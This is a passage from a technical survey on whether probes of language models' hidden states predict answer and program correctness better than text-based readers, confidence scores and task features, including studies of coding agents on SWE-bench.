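This baseline had an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states' 0.683. Together they reached 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline has a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it's unclear whether hidden states add anything across questions. The analysis code also didn't specify how to assign questions of equal size to cross-validation folds. Over 31 random assignments, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and its interval excluded zero in 16.

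The last fact in the baseline is the correct option, which a developer would not have for a new question. Kirin included it because he found that the hidden states contained it. He had trained a probe on the first set to predict which option an answer would eventually give. On 155 answers that turned out to be wrong, it picked the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model gave only 17% of the time. The probe had probably learned to read the solution to the question, since most training answers were correct. For two answers to the same question that ended in different options, it matched each answer's own option 54% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. At this early stage, the hidden states seem to contain more information about the question than about which option a particular attempt will give.

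### Two answers to the same question

In the within-question test on the second set, the probe scored the correct answer higher than the incorrect one in 74% of 73 test pairs. The 95% interval is wide, from 64% to 83%, because these pairs came from only 43 questions. Kirin also scored all 237 available pairs, using for each a probe that was not trained on that pair's question.

| Predictor (within-question test, second set) | 73 test pairs | All 237 pairs |
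|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and question features | 52% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62% | 64% |
| DeBERTa | 72% | 74% |
| TF-IDF | 75% | 76% |
| Probe | 74% | 71% or 74%, depending on the training procedure |

A TF-IDF classifier did as well as the probe and better than a fine-tuned language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The words in the first 48 tokens were enough to tell which of the two answers would be right. The result was less clear on the first set, where the probe beat DeBERTa by about 10 percentage points over all pairs, but DeBERTa was slightly ahead on the 57 test pairs, at 75% against 72%.

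Timing probably explains the result on the second set. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of these pairs and in 52% of the others, where it did about as well as guessing. Always choosing the answer that reached its conclusion later would have been right in 78% of all pairs, more often than the probe or any text reader. That rule can't be applied after only 48 tokens, because nearly all the conclusions come later, but the opening words may already show whether the model is setting out the rules or heading straight for an answer. Kirin found this pattern only after seeing the main result, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

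The mathematics results fit the same explanation but are weak evidence for it. Kirin used 2,000 GSM8K problems and a cut of 96 tokens. The model got 95% of its readable answers right, which left only 85 incorrect answers among 1,907 in the test data. Across questions, adding hidden states to token confidence and facts about the problem raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.678, but the interval for this gain includes zero (−0.039 to 0.156). Within questions, the probe chose correctly in 53% of 253 pairs and the TF-IDF reader in 45%, neither clearly different from guessing. Incorrect solutions to these problems reached their conclusion hardly any earlier than correct ones, so timing gave little indication of correctness.

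A second version of the model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, did not confirm the result either. On the same logic questions, the probe chose correctly in 57% of 102 pairs, with an interval from 46% to 67%. Fewer than half of this model's answers reached a readable conclusion within the token limit. Kirin also had to move the cut to 32 tokens. In the 20 answers he read, most of the text before that point added invented options to the list in the prompt instead of reasoning about the question.

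The positive within-question result therefore comes from one small model on one synthetic task. None of these prediction tests used code, where correctness may be harder to predict from the text. Word choice can reveal that an answer rushes to a conclusion, but the two programs for task 121 use exactly the same words and only one is correct.

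## Whether a model's own hidden states add to outside evidence

Whether hidden states are worth reading depends on whether the alternative is the model's own output (its token probabilities, its stated confidence, or its verdict when asked to check an answer) or a different model that reads the same text. A probe of the hidden states can beat the model's own output using only information that another model could work out from the text, for instance because the original model is bad at putting its assessment into words.

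Privileged information is information about a model's correctness that its hidden states contain and an outside model cannot recover. Only the comparison with an outside model tests for it. It could exist because an outside model doesn't have the first model's weights. For example, the text of a question about someone's birth year doesn't show which birth years a particular model has learned. There is less reason to expect privileged information about a finished program, because its correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it.

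### A direction against the model's own probabilities

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested whether a direction in the hidden states picks the right option in multiple-choice questions more often than the model's probabilities do. The model reads each option after the question, without the others. Armstrong and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token, roughly two thirds of the way through the layers, and subtract the average for the wrong options from the one for the right option. The direction is a mean difference, as in many of the probes for code, and fifty questions with known answers are enough to find it.

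The method depends on subtracting the hidden states of the wrong options. When Armstrong and colleagues instead subtracted the hidden state of a question with no answer, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 66.5% to 27.6%, close to guessing. The resulting direction mostly reflected whether the text contained any answer.

Two common methods turn a model's probabilities into a choice. Cloze scoring measures how probable the words of each option are after the question, without showing the other options. The score depends partly on wording, because the probability is split among "carbon dioxide", "CO2" and every other way to express the same answer. The other method shows all the options with letters and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The model can then weigh the options against each other, and their wording no longer affects the score directly.

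Armstrong and colleagues used cloze scoring as the baseline. On the science questions, the direction beat it by 9.7 to 32 percentage points for five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. But cloze scoring was right only 35% to 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

Beating cloze scoring therefore doesn't show that the hidden states contain more than the model can express in its output. A developer who has a list of options would normally show it to the model, so the model's answer to a prompt with lettered options would be a more relevant baseline. For a fair comparison, the hidden states should also come from a prompt that contains all the options.

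TruthfulQA asks about popular false beliefs, so the model's probabilities are likely to do badly on it, because sentences stating those beliefs are also probable. A direction from fifty TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy by 38 to 52 points over cloze scoring, while a direction from the science questions raised it by only 5 to 13 points. Most of the gain therefore depends on having examples from the same benchmark. The direction may reflect how true answers in TruthfulQA are worded, and the comparison includes no text classifier that could rule this out.

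The method did not improve accuracy when the model had to write its own answers. A model wrote five answers to each TriviaQA question, and one was chosen using the direction from the science questions. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the answer produced by taking the most probable token at each step. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%.

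### Controlling for confidence

Even when a probe predicts errors well on its own, most of what it detects may already be in the model's output. Li and colleagues found little relation between how well hidden states predicted errors alone and how much they added to a baseline of text, probabilities and sampling. For Qwen2.5-7B, hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.944 on catalogue numbers but added almost nothing to the baseline. They added more, about 0.03, on multiple-choice questions, although their AUROC alone was only 0.829. A better way to read the hidden states raised the AUROC on catalogue numbers to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline was still only 0.004.

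A large gain from hidden states can also mean that the baseline is weak. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and sampling statistics, hidden states appeared to add more, but the combined predictor got worse because the hidden states only partly replaced the lost evidence.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured this overlap on a different target. His probes predicted the loss on each token of ordinary text, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 after he controlled for the highest next-token probability and the size of the hidden state, and to 0.211 after he also controlled for entropy. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60.3% of the correlation on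 average.

The remaining signal varied a lot between models. In the Llama family, the model with 1 billion parameters kept a clear signal, while those with 3 and 8 billion had almost none. A result for one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even from the same developer. Carmichael also reports that on question answering, a probe that flags 20% of answers catches about one in eight of the errors that confidence misses. Taken literally, that is worse than flagging 20% at random, which would catch one in five.

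Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) make the most careful comparison with a single output measure in *Confidence Without Cause*, although their target is again something other than correctness. They wrote physics problems in sets of four that differ only in an irrelevant detail. One problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the laboratory's floor area, and asks for the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor area was 10 or 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by almost two thirds between the two versions.

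Mishra and colleagues labelled a set as sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer dropped by at least 0.5 nats from the first version to any of the others. They then tried to predict this label for 135 sets before the model answered:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word counts of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Fitted token entropy | 0.727 |
| Probe for sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Probe trained to predict correctness | 0.766 |

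"Fitted" means that the entropy went through a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe. Mishra and colleagues compared the two predictors by scoring both on random resamples of the 135 sets. The probe's advantage was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the experiment doesn't show which predictor is better. Assuming the interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, establishing a difference this small would take about 1,400 sets. The comparison also slightly favoured the probe, because its layer was the best of 28 on the same data.

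The probe beat word counts by 0.11, so it would have seemed clearly useful if word counts had been the only baseline. Adding hidden states to a combination of nine measurements that don't use them raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. But the interval for this gain just includes zero (−0.001 to 0.137), and part of the gain comes from a poorly fitted baseline, since the nine measurements combined did worse than entropy alone.

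### Reading a reviewer's hidden states

Companies that use a closed coding model can't read its hidden states, but they can run an open model over the finished code and read that model's hidden states instead. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, tested this by training probes to detect security flaws in Python. The training data were pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired, covering four types of weakness such as SQL injection. The test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each repaired by changing a single function. A probe succeeded if it gave the vulnerable function a higher risk score than the repaired one, so guessing would succeed half the time.

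Wiryadi also asked the same models whether each function was vulnerable and compared the probabilities they gave to "yes" for the two functions in each pair. The table shows the percentage of pairs each method ranked correctly.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Devstral Small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 43.8 | 49.0 | 33.6 | 48.6 | 50.3 |
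| Question with worked examples | 44.5 | 56.5 | 35.4 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| Question with step-by-step reasoning | 57.8 | 55.5 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| Probe | 61.2 | 66.2 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 63.4 |

The probe did better in every case, although its lead over step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. The written verdicts were far less useful than the probabilities. In 72% to 97% of pairs, the model gave both functions the same verdict, so a developer could not have ranked them from the verdicts alone.

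The reviewers didn't write the code, so this result is not evidence of privileged information. A probe on a reviewer's hidden states uses only what the model computes from reading text, and anyone can run the same open model on the same functions. The experiment shows that a small classifier trained on labelled pairs extracts more information from a reviewer than asking it a question does. Some of the difference may come from the labels, since the prompts had at most a few worked examples. A text classifier trained on the same pairs would have been a closer comparison for the probe.

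Such a classifier could also have tested whether the probes relied on shortcuts such as length. Repairs often add a check, which makes the repaired function longer. For four of the five models, the selected probe used the maximum of each hidden-state dimension over all tokens, and for the fifth it used a variant. A maximum over more tokens tends to be higher, so these probes could detect length. Pairs that differ by one repair are also an easier test than independently written programs. The directions that Ribeiro and colleagues derived from mutated programs ranked new pairs of this kind well but failed to find the correct program among real candidates on BigCodeBench.

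### Models predicting themselves and each other

If a model has privileged information about its own correctness, it should predict its own errors better than an equally capable model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* with Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They fine-tuned each model twice, once to predict its own correctness and once to predict the other's.

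When the predictor saw the question and the answer, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to knowledge, because Qwen solved 83.5% of the questions and Llama 78.3%. A model that can solve a question can check another model's answer against its own.

To remove this advantage, they repeated the test with only the question. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. They found no advantage for self-prediction with either model. But these accuracies are weak evidence, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and always predicting success would have been about as accurate. If neither predictor learned much from the questions, they would score the same whether or not Llama had privileged information. AUROC would be a better measure for this comparison.

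Xiao and colleagues found similar results without fine-tuning and with other model families. The test is also indirect because it measures what a model can learn to output about itself. A probe might extract more from the same hidden states.

### One text reader for many models

If a model's self-knowledge doesn't help predict whether its answers are correct, a single predictor can learn from the right and wrong answers of many models. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each training example contained the question, the answer, the name of the model that wrote it and whether the answer was correct. For comparison, they also fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-8B, each on the record of a single model. The table shows AUROC on questions that neither kind of predictor saw in training.

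| Answers to assess | Reader trained on that model only | Reader trained on several models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU (not in the shared training data) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU (not in the shared training data) | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQL | 0.838 | 0.891 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQL | 0.901 | 0.929 |

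The shared reader was at least as good in every row, even for two models whose answers were not in its training data. It was also better than the much larger Llama 3 70B at assessing that model's MMLU answers, with an AUROC of 0.849 against 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). The SQL tasks come from Spider, a benchmark in which the model turns an English question into a database query.

More data probably explains part of this. The shared reader was trained on answers from all eight models, so it had eight times as many examples as each separate reader. The Qwen3-8B row compares two fine-tuned copies of the same model, so it measures the benefit of the larger training set and can't show whether self-knowledge exists.

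The shared reader depends mostly on what models have in common. In a test where it was given only the question, the chosen letter and the model's name, removing the name lowered its AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847. A reader trained on a single model had 0.810. Adding the chosen letter to the question raised the shared reader's accuracy by seven percentage points and that of readers trained on a single model by four, which suggests that the shared reader had become better at using its own knowledge to check answers.

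The shared reader's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones carried over to new questions better than its probabilities did. When trained on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.896, about the same as a reader trained on TriviaQA (0.895). But its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the reader trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered the error to 0.031.

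All these tests compare answers to different questions, so a model that reads only the text can gain by recognising hard questions. They show that such a model can do well without access to hidden states. None of them includes a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so they don't show whether adding that access would improve the predictions further.

### Questions on which models disagree

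In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran each question through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, and trained linear probes on the hidden states at the end of the question. A self-probe uses a model's own hidden states to predict whether it will answer correctly, and an outside probe uses another model's. They also trained probes on an embedding model of similar size, which doesn't answer questions.

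Three of the datasets test factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K, a newer set modelled on GSM8K). Across all questions, self-probes had no reliable advantage over the best outside probe. On the factual questions, only Gemma's self-probe beat the best outside probe. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, which suggests that they represent questions well in general.

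Ashuach and colleagues argue that this result could hide privileged information, because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions.

Agreement between models can hide the information in a model's own hidden states. Suppose models A and B each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, and are either both right or both wrong on 800 of them. If a probe on B's hidden states predicts B's success perfectly, using its predictions for A gives an AUROC of 0.80. If A's own hidden states indicate A's success correctly 80% of the time, a self-probe also has an AUROC of 0.80. The two probes look equally good, although only the self-probe uses information from A.

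The solution Ashuach and colleagues chose was to look only at disagreements:

1. Train the self-probe and the outside probe on all the training questions.
2. From the test questions, keep those that one of the two models answered correctly and the other incorrectly.
3. Compare the AUROC of the two probes on these questions, without retraining them.

On factual questions, the self-probe now had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage is small. Ashuach and colleagues describe it as about 5%, which is the share of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1 that the self-probe closes. In a later comparison that added the larger Qwen3-32B, both as a model to predict and as an outside source, the differences in AUROC were:

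| Dataset | Self-probe advantage, all questions | Self-probe advantage, disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | −0.014 to 0.017 | 0.000 to 0.032 |
| TriviaQA | −0.010 to 0.018 | 0.015 to 0.034 |
| HotpotQA | −0.012 to 0.021 | 0.015 to 0.025 |

A model's own hidden states gave no advantage in mathematics. On MATH questions where two models disagreed, the difference was between −0.011 and −0.004. There was also no advantage on GSM1K, but that result is much less precise because any two of the smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

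The self-probe's advantage on factual questions appears at a depth that fits the idea that the models are recalling facts. It was near zero in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the model, and then grew. There was no such trend on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. On factual questions, probes on the hidden states for these lists kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing, but on GSM1K they fell to chance. Much of what the factual probes detect is therefore the model's familiarity with the subject.

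### A handicap for the outside probe

An advantage on questions where the two models disagree doesn't prove that a model's own hidden states contain privileged information, because selecting these questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. In the example above, the outside probe learned to predict that A will be right whenever B is, and wrong whenever B is. It is therefore always wrong on questions that only one of them answers correctly.

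| Probe for A's success | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| On B's hidden states, which reveal B's success perfectly | 0.80 | 0 |
| On A's hidden states, which are right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| On A's hidden states, which contain no information | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method in the last row outperforms the outside probe on disagreements, even though it uses no information about A. So the self-probe's advantage can come entirely from information in the other model's hidden states about that model.

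Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that disagreements are harder questions near the boundary of what a model knows. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both probes equally, whereas the outside probes got much worse and the self-probes kept an advantage. However, the handicap would also produce this pattern.

From the published differences and percentages, we can estimate that for the three smaller models, the self-probes had an AUROC of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on disagreements, and the best outside probes roughly 0.48 to 0.56. On all questions, both kinds scored between about 0.73 and 0.81. The self-probes were close to guessing on the questions that are supposed to reveal privileged information.

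Even so, some of these models probably do have privileged information about facts. If no model's hidden states contained information specific to that model, there would be no handicap, and self-probes should not win so consistently. But the test can't show which models have this information or how much. The comparison with the embedding model supports a modest effect, because that model has no record of right and wrong answers that could mislead its probe. Self-probes had a small advantage over it on all factual questions and none on mathematics.

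A more direct test would be to train one predictor on the question's text and other models' hidden states, then add the target model's own hidden states and measure the gain on all questions. Li and colleagues used this method with output evidence. The gain on all questions is also the number a developer needs, because a real system has to handle every question and can't know in advance where two models will disagree.

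### Recall and truth

Hidden states that show whether a model has recalled something about a subject don't necessarily show whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whom many texts connect with Chicago. A model can use this strong association to fill in "Chicago" as the place he studied, which their answer key counts as correct, or as the place he was born, which is wrong.

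To separate errors of this kind from others, Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They stopped later tokens from drawing on the tokens that name the subject and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classified an error as associated with the subject if the prediction changed more than it did on average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

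Existing detection methods separated the 7,381 unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for the 1,406 associated errors. After it was trained to refuse questions it would get wrong, the model refused 82% of the questions with unassociated errors but only 33% of those with associated errors.

The definition of associated errors makes some of this unavoidable, because it selects errors in which the model depends on the subject as strongly as in correct answers. Cheang and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the hidden states for the subject's name, which the definition doesn't use. These hidden states were about as large in associated errors as in correct answers, and smaller in unassociated errors.

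Associated errors made up 16% of all errors but about 29% of those on the most popular subjects. A probe that looks reliable on a benchmark full of obscure people may therefore do worse on the questions users ask most often. The finding also limits the value of privileged information about facts. Whether a model has learned about a subject depends on its training, so its own hidden states can show this better than another model's. But they may look much the same whether the model recalls the right fact or the wrong one.

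Kazei draws a similar distinction between refusing a question and answering it correctly. A refusal is the model's own decision, so its hidden states must contain it, while correctness is a relation between the answer and the world that the model need not represent. The evidence for self-knowledge is stronger when the target is behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each made a decision about a case and explained it. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger. A model may therefore have useful information about what it will do but not about whether that will be right.

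### The missing test on programs

Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Ashuach and colleagues tested programs in a general-purpose language such as Python. SQL is the closest language tested, but a query is usually short and has no loops like the one that goes wrong in task 121. Ashuach and colleagues say their study leaves out coding, which they call a mixed domain.

Their results suggest that a model's own hidden states could help more on some kinds of programming task than on others. Calling a library function correctly depends partly on recalling its name and arguments, so the model's own hidden states might help there. Competition problems depend more on reasoning, where self-probes had no advantage. Chiu and Liu report the only comparable result on code. At the start of writing, Qwen's hidden states predicted LLaDA's success on short Python tasks as well as LLaDA's own did, but this result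 doesn't cover finished programs.

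## Coding agents that edit and test over many steps

A coding agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to the model's prompt. To fix a bug in an existing project, the model searches the files, edits some of them, runs tests, reads the output and often edits again. This can take dozens of steps.

The correctness label changes during a coding agent's run. The program fails the tests for the bug at the start, may pass them after one edit, and may fail them again after the next. A predictor therefore has to assess the program at a given moment.

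If the agent has just run the right tests and they passed, anyone can read this in the transcript, the record of the agent's commands and their results. The hidden states after that line can also contain the result, so a successful probe may only be detecting what a test has already shown.

### Probes on 22,714 agent runs

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) moved from probes on single functions to probes on whole runs. They used two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. The tasks were the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and 731 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. Each model attempted each task up to ten times, which produced 22,714 runs in total. The median run had 52 steps and two edits.

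The experiment had four steps:

1. After every edit, the software checked four properties of the program: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes all the benchmark's tests, whether it fails fewer tests than at the start, and whether it breaks any test that passed at the start.
2. Every token the model wrote got the labels of the most recent edit. Tokens before the first edit got the labels of the original project.
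3. Silva and colleagues recorded the hidden state of every fifth token at layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40.
4. They trained a logistic regression probe for each property and layer, and tested it on tasks that were not in the training data.

The table shows the AUROC at the best layer.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
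| Passes all tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Probes predicted full correctness best from the middle layers. The highest AUROC was always at layer 21 or 31, while layer 1 gave 0.59 to 0.66 and layer 40 gave 0.65 to 0.78. These probes also kept much of their AUROC when Silva and colleagues trained them on one benchmark and tested them on the other, with 0.65 and 0.67 for Laguna and 0.77 and 0.78 for Qwen.

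### What the shuffled labels rule out

The study's only control is a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, which had an AUROC of about 0.50. This shows that the probes did not succeed just by memorising their training labels. But shuffling breaks every connection between the labels and the transcript, so the control can't show whether the same information was available in the text. Silva and colleagues don't include a baseline that uses the text, the length of the run or the difficulty of the task.

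A predictor could score well just by tracking progress through the run. The original project always fails the tests for the issue, so every token before the first edit is labeled "incorrect". Suppose an agent makes one edit halfway through each run, and half of these edits are correct. Then half of all tokens come before the edit and are incorrect, a quarter come after a correct edit, and a quarter come after an incorrect one. A predictor that uses only whether the agent has made its edit would rank two thirds of the incorrect tokens below every correct token and tie the other third with the correct tokens. Ties count as half, so its AUROC would be 2/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83, even though it can't tell a correct edit from an incorrect one.

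These numbers are invented, and the study doesn't report how well such a rule would do on the real runs. A simple before-and-after distinction might also help explain why the probes worked better for Qwen, since it may account for more of Qwen's labels. The median Qwen run had one edit on Verified and two on Pro, compared with two and four for Laguna. Silva and colleagues interpret the better probe results for Qwen as a sign that its hidden states represent the program more strongly.

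Test output is another possible source of the signal. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by a related model, Qwen3.6-27B, at the moment when one of the agent's tests first passed. In 52% of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that holds the benchmark's hidden tests, and 72% of those programs were correct. When it had run other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, 60% were correct. A passing test is therefore far from proof that a program is correct, but it's a useful clue for a predictor that also has to score all the moments before the first edit.

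Test results may be less useful for predicting how the whole run will end. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between solved and unsolved tasks in how often commands that ran agent-written tests ended with an error code. Such a code can also come from a broken environment or another command in the same step.

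The probes can also raise their AUROC by using differences between tasks, because it pools tokens from all of them. This makes the results for parsing on SWE-bench Pro look suspicious. At layer 1, where a hidden state has drawn on the earlier text only once, the AUROC was already 0.76 for Laguna and 0.73 for Qwen, almost as high as at the best layer. Only 52% to 57% of the labels were positive, although most projects should compile before an agent edits them. The check may have failed for certain languages or projects regardless of the edits, and the probe may have learned to recognise those languages or projects. The probe did little better than guessing when transferred to Verified, where nearly all the programs parse.

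The probes for full correctness transferred between the two benchmarks, which makes it less likely that they only detected particular projects. They could still have been detecting progress or test output, because both benchmarks used the same harness and started each run with a failing project.

### Predicting edits in advance

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the program's label up to 50 steps later. To keep the same tokens at every distance, they left out the last 50 steps of each run, and therefore all the shorter runs. The approximate AUROC for full correctness with Laguna was:

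| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

They conclude that the model represents the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps before making them, and call this its latent programming horizon. The AUROC falls steeply until about 25 steps and then levels off slightly above 0.5.

But a probe may predict the label 25 steps later without predicting any edits. The label can change only when the agent edits the program, and Laguna made only about three edits per run on Verified, so the program is often unchanged ten steps later. In those cases, a probe that assesses only the current program would also get the later label right. The study doesn't report results separately for moments followed by an edit or by a change in the label.

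Task difficulty is the same at every step, which could explain why the AUROC stays above 0.5 at long distances. The current program also limits what the agent is likely to do next. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's stated confidence partway through a run predicts the outcome better on coding tasks than on web research. The proposed explanation is that edits persist and constrain later steps, while an agent doing web research can change direction more easily. Some of what happens later is therefore predictable from the current step, even if the model has no plan.

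### A comparison that could settle the question

To find out whether the hidden states add anything to the transcript, an experiment could use the same runs and labels as Silva and colleagues:

1. Train a text reader on the transcript up to the token where the probe reads the hidden state.
2. Combine its score with the number of steps and edits so far, the latest test result, and the success rate of other runs on the same task.
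3. Add the hidden states and measure how much the AUROC rises on new tasks.
4. Repeat the comparison within tasks, using pairs of moments with the same number of edits and the same latest test result, where one program is correct and the other is not.
5. For predictions about the future, keep only moments where an edit changes the label before the target step.

A gain in the fourth step would be the most convincing, because progress, test results and task difficulty could no longer explain it. Most of this analysis should be possible, since the transcripts are public and each task has about ten runs.

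*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) already compared Verified runs of the same task, but with a different label, whether the whole run succeeded. Linear probes predicted this label from the hidden state after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns. The average AUROC within tasks was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. The Laguna data were sufficient to detect an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, so a weaker signal could still exist.

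When all Laguna runs were pooled, three simple measures of length beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09. The hidden states also encoded run length and project identity almost perfectly. Silva and colleagues' probes could therefore have used both as shortcuts too, but this doesn't prove that they did. The hidden states came from early in the run, probably before most of the edits and test results that could show whether the current program works.

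FailFast, from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), is the closest thing to the missing text reader. It is a fine-tuned language model with 0.6 billion parameters that takes as input the issue and the agent's last eight steps. Its training labels include the share of the required tests that pass after each edit. With a threshold that flags about 15% of successful runs, it flagged 58.1% of Qwen3.6-27B's failed runs, compared with 44.9% without the recent steps and 48.5% without the issue. A rule based only on the number of steps flagged 40.7%.

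The transcript therefore contains useful information beyond its length, although some of FailFast's success may come from recognising hard tasks. Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC or compare the monitor with a probe on the agent's hidden states.

*Claim Laundering* (2026) compared hidden-state probes with a text classifier on agents that operate apps and websites. Both predicted whether the agent's last action had taken effect. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 for the classifier, which saw only the text. The classifier may have done worse because failures were often implicit in long descriptions of the screen.

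A comparison on coding agents should also use more than one harness. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three models with six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model's success rate varied by 28 to 44 percentage points between harnesses. Devstral Small solved 22 tasks with mini-SWE-agent and 54 with OpenHands. The mistakes and test output may therefore be quite different when a probe trained with one harness is used with another.

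### Tasks that no agent solved

A developer without access to hidden states can still examine the task and watch what the agent does. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents, which combined eight harnesses with 14 models. Nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these tasks, 29 were solved by every agent, 55 by none, and the other 416 by only some.

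The size of the required change does not fully explain which tasks none of these agents solved. Twelve of the 55 unsolved tasks need at most ten changes in a single file, and human annotators estimated that each would take less than an hour. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these twelve with 25 tasks that need similarly small changes and that every agent solved.

Five of 90 task features differed between solved and unsolved tasks at the 5% significance level. Chance alone would produce about that many, but the clearest difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A correct solution had to fix an average of 2.4 failing tests in the unsolved tasks and 1.2 in the solved ones (p < 0.001). Unsolved tasks were also more likely to include code that reproduces the bug (67% versus 24%). The other three features describe the benchmark's tests, which a developer with a new issue would not have.

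Judging from the transcripts, a better explanation is that the best agents usually made the change in the wrong part of the program's design, even though they found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on certain screens and then saves the doubled value, so the resolution doubles again each time someone reloads the figure. The correct three-line change saves the original value. The agent instead tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files that control the display.

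The agents' changes passed their own tests, so test output would have misled a predictor here. Some of these tasks may also be unsolved because the benchmark's tests accept only one particular solution.

### Long runs and early edits

Earlier studies found that failed runs are longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same for each of the 19 agents, with failed runs 14% to 112% longer on average. But every agent also takes more steps on harder tasks, so difficulty could cause both the longer runs and the failures.

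In a comparison of different agents on the same task, the relationship reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 63% of the 416 tasks that had both. This comparison holds the task constant but not the agent, so the difference may arise because agents that solve more tasks also tend to take more steps.

Three habits were also related to an agent's overall success rate:

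| Habit | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Takes more steps before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Spends more of the first ten steps editing | −0.78 |
| Spends more of the run on tests and other checks | +0.50 |

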